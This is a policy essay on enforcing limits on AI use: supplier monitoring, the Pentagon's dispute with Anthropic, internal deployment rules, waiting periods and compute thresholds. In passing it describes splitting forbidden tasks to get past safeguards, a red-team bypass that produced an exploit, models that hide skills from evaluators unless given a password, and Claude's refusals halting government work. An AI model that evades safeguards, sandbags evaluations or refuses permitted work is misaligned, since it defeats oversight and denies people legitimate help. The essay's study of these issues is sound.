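Approval has the same weakness as an export license, however. Anthropic checks the organization before granting access, but afterward it has to rely on monitoring to catch an employee who misuses the account or a thief who steals the password. Users without approval can also try to get past Fable's safeguards by splitting a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless.

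The same method would do little to enforce limits on ordinary business use. Fable can read a claim file and draft a refusal, and neither task involves cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic could in principle create an approved tier for claims handling, but it would have to verify that the insurer employed enough examiners and that they read the files, which a labor inspector is better placed to do.

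### The Pentagon's contract

In March 2025, the US Defense Department began using a version of Claude built for national security work. It got the model through partner companies, whose terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and strike a target by itself.

Anthropic had no way to enforce these terms technically. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the department's requests or the risk score the model recorded for each one, and it couldn't alter or shut down the model after delivering it.

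In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide the model without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

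Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

The company won the first case. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials had emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban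 and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic lost the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The majority also gave weight to refusals by Claude, which Anthropic trains to decline some tasks. These refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Lin had described one such incident at a federal health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and she found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

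The contract terms limited how the model could be used, and nobody could observe a breach, whereas a trained refusal limits what the model will do and works without monitoring. The appeals court mainly feared that an overly constrained model could stop in the middle of a military operation. That fear applies to the refusals, which signing the "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't by itself have removed. But the contract terms could also cause uncertainty, because the two sides had disagreed about whether the terms covered an operation already under way.

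On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, based on three earlier cases, that the court would probably agree. For now, the appeals ruling lets the Defense Department keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

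### Who should set the limits?

The government's strongest argument is that elected leaders answer for military decisions, and a commander can't pause an operation to ask whether a software contract permits the next step. A defense official said that Anthropic had proposed requiring the department to call for permission whenever it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses.

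Some judges also worried that nobody can fully predict what these models will do. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every supplier's models, so it seems a weak reason to single out Anthropic's. It also partly supports Anthropic's view that Claude isn't reliable enough to control weapons.

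Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the department. It argued that it knew best how its own models fail, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. If the law does have that gap, "all lawful uses" is a weak limit. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that, in its request for a rehearing, the company warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

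The two sides disagree less than their insults suggest. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose any AI supplier, so the legal dispute is mostly about what else it may do to a company that refuses. It is harder to decide whether a contract negotiation is a good way to set limits on how AI may be used to watch citizens. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic's terms could restrain the department only while it used Claude, whereas an act of Congress would bind it whichever supplier it used.

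### What suppliers report

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including some engaged in scams, hacking and political propaganda. In the first half of 2025 it sent 75,027 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, up from 947 a year earlier. The increase could reflect more users, new features for uploading images, better detection or more abuse.

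Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret, because one customer can open thousands. Anthropic traced 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. A high count may mean that a supplier is vigilant or that its accounts are too easy to open. An outside auditor could estimate how much misuse suppliers miss by sending them planted requests, as airports test screeners with images of weapons. The figures also reveal little about how well suppliers enforce use-based rules, because the cases they publicize are mostly crimes and attacks on the suppliers themselves. These cases rarely involve violations such as an insurer's staff approving refusals without reading them.

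### Available controls and proposals

Ansari rates 20 controls by how close they are to use.

| Status | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available now | 15 | Account identity, token counts, output filters, rate limits, suspension |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside sealed hardware |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer |
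| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

"Available" means that a major supplier already sells the underlying technology, not that it is good enough for a regulator. For example, suppliers can record the region they routed a request to, but that record doesn't prove which computer processed it. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

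The unfinished controls would mainly help an outsider check a supplier's or customer's claims about which model ran and where. They wouldn't show whether a person reviewed the answer. An existing control can block an AI agent's next action until someone approves it, but it records only the approval, which doesn't prove that the person reviewed the action, as with the refusals Cigna's doctors approved.

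Ansari found that no control was adequate against a state that has advanced technical skills and runs the model itself. Anthropic was in a similar situation with the Pentagon, because it could not see the requests or shut the model down.

### Ways around a supplier

Some developers publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. A firm that uses one of these open-weight models has no account for a supplier to close, and it can retrain the model to remove built-in refusals. The insurer would lose little by switching to one, because it doesn't need the best AI available to deny claims. If it prefers to keep renting, it can sign up with another supplier, unless suppliers start sharing lists of banned customers.

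Honest customers also have good reasons to keep their requests private, since a law firm may send a model privileged documents and a hospital may send medical records. OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of data retention entirely. Anthropic requires 30 days of records for Fable and Mythos, and some businesses objected to Anthropic holding them. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. When the plan first leaked, Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that a copy would still have to exist. But an investigator who needs the customer's help to read that copy is in much the same position as an inspector who relies on a firm's own access logs.

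Suppliers also want to keep their customers. The insurer spends $10 million a year on AI. A supplier that cuts it off over unread refusals loses that money to a rival, while a supplier that does nothing usually faces no penalty. Anthropic did keep its two military limits, but it says the resulting designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will have noticed that loss.

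A legislature could penalize suppliers that ignore customers' breaches, for instance by fining those that knowingly serve a customer after a regulator has found it in breach. The regulator would detect the breaches, and the supplier would only have to close the account. If the law also punished suppliers for customers' breaches they had found themselves, suppliers would have a reason to stop looking for them.

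## Limits on AI use inside AI developers

When an AI developer uses its own model, there is no outside supplier to monitor the use or close the account. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their models to write code, run experiments and help design the next generation. A developer can benefit from this internal deployment for months without releasing anything. A limit on internal deployment would still be a use-based rule, but it would restrict the use of AI for AI research.

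The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, possibly faster than people can check the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

### Nothing to release

Many rules on advanced AI take effect when a developer releases a model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to speed up its research, and releases only the successor in June. These rules would apply only to the successor, although the January model had already done five months of work, perhaps without anyone outside the company testing it.

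*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes three reasons why models used only inside their developer escape oversight. The first is unclear scope. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid developers from deploying a model without complying with its testing program. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally.

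Regulators assess a model at one moment. Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, but a developer can change an internal model daily. It might assess the model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. Each change could look minor, but by March the system could do much more than the one the developer assessed.

The third is a lack of information. Customers, researchers and competitors notice things about a released model, while a regulator may not know that an internal one exists. The bill in Congress would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask.

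Outsiders who see only released models can also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one sudden jump followed by a return to the old rate. Adding its recent internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate and made a single jump less convincing.

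Internal models can also be riskier than the public versions. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the EU have laws that partly cover internal use. These laws require developers to assess and report risks, but none limits how much research AI may do.

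| Law | Dates | Main duties on internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published risk framework, confidential summaries every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | The same, plus registration with the state |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Risk management throughout a model's life, if the Act covers the model |

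The two state laws are nearly identical on this subject. A developer large enough to be covered must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer that gives a model to 50 researchers for a month could call this testing rather than extensive use.

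New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also has a register that at least shows officials which companies to ask about, while California has none. California's law protects certain safety staff who report problems, but New York's doesn't.

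The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and officials receive summaries instead of test results. Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries. State officials therefore rely on developers to report on themselves, much as Medicare relied on nursing homes to report their own staffing.

The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development doesn't qualify for the exemption, but nobody has tested this. Even if they are right, the Act may not cover an unreleased model that a developer uses only in San Francisco. The EU's code of practice requires developers to submit a detailed report when they put a model on the market.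 If they only use the model internally, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, and a report if there is a serious incident.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal rules that would go further. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block internal use as well as release.

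### Over 90 percent, or 26 percent

A legislature could limit automated research directly by capping the share of research that AI does. Anthropic has published two figures that might be used to measure this share. In a securities filing, it said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

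If the law capped AI's share at 50 percent, Anthropic would be far over the limit on the first measure but could nearly double AI's share on the second and still comply.

Both figures can be accurate because writing code is only part of research. A researcher who thinks of an experiment, asks Claude to program it and interprets the results has led the work, even if Claude wrote every line. The share of code is easier to check because software teams record each change, although engineers can submit AI-written code under their own names. The share of work that AI leads is closer to what people fear about self-improvement, but somebody has to judge who led each piece. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, so a new model that rates more strictly could lower the figure even if the company worked the same way as before.

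A third measure is how much AI speeds up progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the 2, or 40 percent of current progress.

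But METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. By the same arithmetic, AI accounts for 7 percent of current progress at the low end and 52 percent at the high end. The calculation is crude because the 80 percent is a subjective estimate and the old pace already included some help from AI.

| Measure of AI's share | Figure | Under a 50 percent cap |
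| --- | --- | --- |
| Code contributions | Over 90 percent | Breach |
| Work that AI led | 26 percent | Compliance |
| Progress due to AI, calculated from METR's figures | 7 to 52 percent | Unclear |

Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up work inside a developer. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

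Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large rise in code output may mean a much smaller rise in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs both. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects. If a company then writes ten times as much code, a lot of it must be code it wouldn't have bothered to write before. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas because each took a day or two to program. A cap on AI-written code would stop many of these extra experiments but might do much less to slow progress.

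A developer could also comply with a cap without reducing its use of AI. If AI leads 26 of 100 projects and the cap is 25 percent, the developer can start four more projects led by people, and AI's share falls to 26 out of 104, or 25 percent. Or it could name a human lead for projects that AI runs, much as employers have given receptionists the title of manager.

Some developers already set thresholds for themselves and face the same difficulty. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed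 that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. With a margin of error this wide, a developer can honestly report being below almost any limit near the middle of the range.

### Reviewers, forbidden tasks and computing power

A rule could require a minimum number of human reviewers instead of capping AI's share of the work. The minimum would probably have to depend on how much work the AI does, because a developer can change the number of AI agents by merging or splitting them. Suppose AI writes two million lines of code a week for a developer, and a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 5,000 hours a week, or 125 reviewers working 40 hours each. If the AI's output doubled, the developer would need 250 reviewers.

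Such a rule would slow automated research to the speed at which people can read, which may be what its supporters want. Developers would be tempted to have a second model summarize each change and to count anyone who read the summary as a reviewer. Still, developers have more reason than Cigna had to want real review, since a mistake can ruin an expensive training run.

A task prohibition might forbid AI to start a large training run, give itself new permissions or alter the software that monitors it, unless a person approves. This seems easier to enforce than most of the human-decision rules for employers and insurers. Large training runs are rare, so a developer can have several people spend days examining each one, and computing records would show whether a run took place. The rule would be less effective at controlling small experiments, because AI can run thousands of them. Those experiments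 may produce much of the progress in AI.

The law could instead limit how much computing power a developer spends on AI research, whether people or AI do the work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees more promise in such a cap than Amodei does. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a person or an AI led an experiment. But the cap would also slow research that people do without AI, and a developer could disguise experiments as computing for customers.

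### Fourteen days

A waiting period doesn't require anybody to measure AI's share of research. Amodei suggests that the law should forbid developers to use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the period. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic would try a shorter wait. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

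The 14-day wait starts when training ends, but that date can be hard to determine. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other data, then train it further on particular skills, saving working copies along the way. The announcement doesn't make clear whether researchers may use an unfinished copy the week before training ends. A developer could also declare a model finished and keep adjusting it during the wait. And if a developer normally tests a model for two weeks before giving it to researchers, the rule wouldn't delay their access.

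Another possible starting date is the day a model becomes available to most employees. According to Brinsa, METR used this date to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The date is easy to find in company records, but a small research team could use the model for weeks before it. A stricter rule would use the end of training as the starting date and also ban research use of unfinished copies.

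Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law's wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could therefore avoid a wait by improving its model in small steps. Ten updates that each make the model 2 percent better would together make it about 22 percent better, though no single update would look significant.

"Research aimed at improving capabilities" is harder still to define. It clearly includes using the new model to design a better training method, and presumably includes having it write training data for its successor. But suppose the product team uses the new model to improve a coding tool for customers, and Anthropic's researchers use the same tool. The product team wasn't aiming to improve future models, but its work will help improve them.

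Anthropic holds most of the evidence of whether it complies, including logs of its internal model use. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. Parekh (2026) compares them to bank supervisors. The evaluators could check which teams had permission to use the new model during the 14 days, read a sample of the requests and talk to the researchers. The check would be simplest if Anthropic blocked the model for all research by default and listed every exception. The FBI's searches for Americans fell sharply after it stopped including the surveillance data by default.

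For METR's investigation, Anthropic provided internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, but could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask for access to the unreleased models themselves and didn't receive it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but it wouldn't justify withholding them from a government inspector who is bound to secrecy.

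Anthropic faces no penalty for breaking the wait, because it is a voluntary experiment that the company can change or end. If a law required the wait, the fine for breaking it would have to be large. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and a two-week lead over a rival could easily be worth more than that to a frontier developer.

### Safety research or capabilities research?

Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, Parekh reports. There is a good case for this exception, since safety researchers presumably want to study the newest model as soon as possible and AI can help with defensive work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models.

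But the exception gives developers an opportunity to relabel capabilities research as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably or to notice its own mistakes makes it both safer and more useful. Suppose a safety team spends the first week using the new model to build software that designs, runs and grades experiments on deception. On day eight, another team uses the software, without the new model, to run experiments on programming skill. The new model has then sped up capabilities research before the wait is over, even though nobody has lied.

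The boundary between capabilities work and safety work may become harder to police as staff move from one to the other. Parekh writes that dozens of technical staff have already moved from Anthropic's capability teams to safety and security, and over 100 more are moving. That is probably good for safety, but these people know how to improve capabilities, so it will be harder to tell from their job titles what they are doing.

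An evaluator could test how clear the boundary between safety and capabilities work is by having two people separately classify the same 300 requests from the waiting period. The rule might be enforceable if they disagreed on only 10, but with 100 disagreements, a developer could defend almost any borderline use.

A stricter rule would cover results as well as purpose, and keep anything the safety team built with the new model from capability researchers until the wait ended. San Francisco's ban on using facial recognition results from other agencies is similar. The drawback is that safety researchers couldn't immediately share useful tools with the people building the next model, who may need them most.

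### What a wait would achieve

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Each estimate is the middle value of a wide range and assumes that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid automation. Estimates for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
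| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait sets research back by much less than 14 days per generation, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as without AI, and 2.4 times as fast with the new one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take 28 days without AI. With the new model, they would have done it in 11.7 days, so the delay is 2.3 days. Over six generations, that adds up to two weeks. The speeds are invented, but the example shows why the estimates are modest.

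Häggström, who wants developers to stop, calculates a total delay of 84 days by assuming six generations and no progress during each wait. He calls this estimate optimistic and still finds the offer hopelessly inadequate.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime and the later training run can use better methods. Lifland thinks the project's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

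Small delays could still be useful if they come at the right time. A delay gives a developer a chance to discover that a model is deceptive or badly flawed before the model influences its successor. It also lets developers and evaluators practice a procedure that a government might later need to extend. Because there are so few frontier developers, placing several evaluators in each would be far easier than inspecting every employer that uses AI.

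The objection about rivals is serious. Parekh notes Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If only one developer waited 90 days, it could lose much of its lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 it recommended to commercial pressure. Häggström replies that a company that risks destroying the world should slow down whatever its competitors do.

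A shared rule would reduce that problem among American companies, but not with China. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, and therefore probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

If Anthropic sold a new model to the public on day ten of the waiting period, a competitor could use it for capabilities research while Anthropic's own researchers still couldn't. The proposed legal wait might cover the competitor too, but Anthropic would see only the competitor's requests, which could look like ordinary programming. To make the rule work, a developer might have to delay the release until the wait ended, which would keep the model from hospitals, schools and everyone else for up to three months.

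## Capability controls on the same tests

Every capability-based control depends on identifying the models it covers. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier, for example, works only if someone can tell which models do. Governments have tried measuring the computation used to train a model, testing the finished model for dangerous abilities, and examining it before release.

### Counting operations

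The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26, ten times higher. A developer can estimate the number before training begins:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterward. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total.

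| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations | EU threshold | California threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The formula is simple enough that two honest engineers should get nearly the same answer. But DeepSeek reported that V3, released five months after Llama 3.1, beat it on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. A law with a threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered Llama 3.1 but not V3, the stronger model by those results.

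Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models becoming dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that used this number before SB 53 did, mostly wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. It can also be unclear which operations count, because developers use one model to write training data for another, restart failed runs, and keep training a model after its main run. In 2025, observers put this later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. If a main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 15 percent of the total, the model ends up at about 1.06 × 10^26, just over California's threshold. SB 53 counts later training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to differ on other counting questions, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

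### Testing for danger

A test of what a model can do is closer to what people worry about. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach for hacking. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

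The benchmark is classified, so a developer can't look up its threshold the way it can look up the 10^26 threshold. Officials have a reason for secrecy, since a published test would help developers train models to score just below the threshold and might help attackers. But secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside government to check whether officials treat companies alike.

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. The same model can score much higher with more time to think, a web browser or a program that lets it retry. Its capability is therefore a range, and a regulator has to choose which point in that range to use.

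### What an outsider can see

Capability-based controls do best on observation, because there are few frontier developers and large training runs are hard to hide. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes. An employer's use of software to dismiss people is harder to observe, because it requires only an account.

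The power bill shows that a big computation took place, but not what the finished model can do. Inspectors depend on evaluations for that, and evaluations can miss abilities. If a model writes a working exploit, the evaluator knows it can, but if it fails, the evaluator knows only that it failed with those prompts and tools. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password the models seemed to lack the skill, but further training on a few good examples often fully restored it. An inspector who can retrain a model can therefore find abilities that questioning alone would miss.

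Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, wants the law to punish harmful conduct and treat tests before release only as a baseline, because they can't cover every tool and context. Stoica chairs several AI companies, which have an interest in light rules on models. His argument is less persuasive for the worst harms. A driver who causes a crash can lose his license afterward, but a penalty of that kind is not much use after a biological attack.

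### Smaller, cheaper and copied models

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold can often get the same ability another way. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics because it used more computing power on each question. The threshold doesn't count computing power used after training. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) studied cheap ways to improve finished models, such as better prompting and extra training on particular tasks. Many raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

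Training also becomes more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about a sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute required would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months.

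Epoch AI's better-known estimate is about the cost of running models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 169-fold over two years. For a training threshold, the better divisor is 36, from two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency. Dividing by 169 would be a mistake because the price of running a model falls partly through cheaper chips and competition among suppliers, neither of which changes the arithmetic needed to train it.

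The 169-fold figure does matter for what people can do with existing models. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in 100 attempts. If the price of an attempt falls 169-fold, someone who could afford one attempt can afford 169, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1 percent to 82 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which one worked. A regulator who judged the model safe because it usually failed would have to reassess it, even though nobody had retrained it.

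Other estimates of the price fall are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put it at five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index covering 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality only about halved each year, and that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, since Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu measured prices across the market. Roodman and Bye's measure is the relevant one for someone who wants an old ability cheaply, such as an insurer refusing claims. They also find that the fall slows with age, from 75-fold a year when a performance level is new to 4.7-fold two years later.

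Falling costs make a fixed threshold less accurate in two ways. Efficient models with dangerous abilities fall below it, while cheaper computing lets more companies train ordinary models above it. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Copying a model through distillation is another route, and so are open weights. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a control on release may delay wide access to an ability by about a year. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the chain.

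The American framework does not cover open models. An adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese models. Congress might not be able to regulate open models easily. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to doing so.

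### The June 2026 withdrawal

The strongest sanction any government has used against an AI model took effect within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

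The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned for all users on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos returned only for a set of approved American organizations.

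This is the company's own account, and officials may have had other evidence. But if the account is right, the government withdrew a model over something that much weaker models could do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic now proposes scoring each way around a model's safeguards by how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

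In terms of Becker's formula, the fine was enormous, since Anthropic lost the revenue from its two best models overnight. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial by comparison. But firms can learn what to avoid from a sanction only if they know the rule, and Anthropic hadn't broken any published one. The main lesson for other developers was to do as the government asked.

OpenAI seems to have learned this. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal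 publication Lawfare in October, notes that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

Critics on the right share some of these worries. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the administration seemed likely to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor had. Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to grant it openly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight. According to an article in Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorizes, but this would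 do little to help a developer with 90 minutes to comply.

### Which rule can act before the harm

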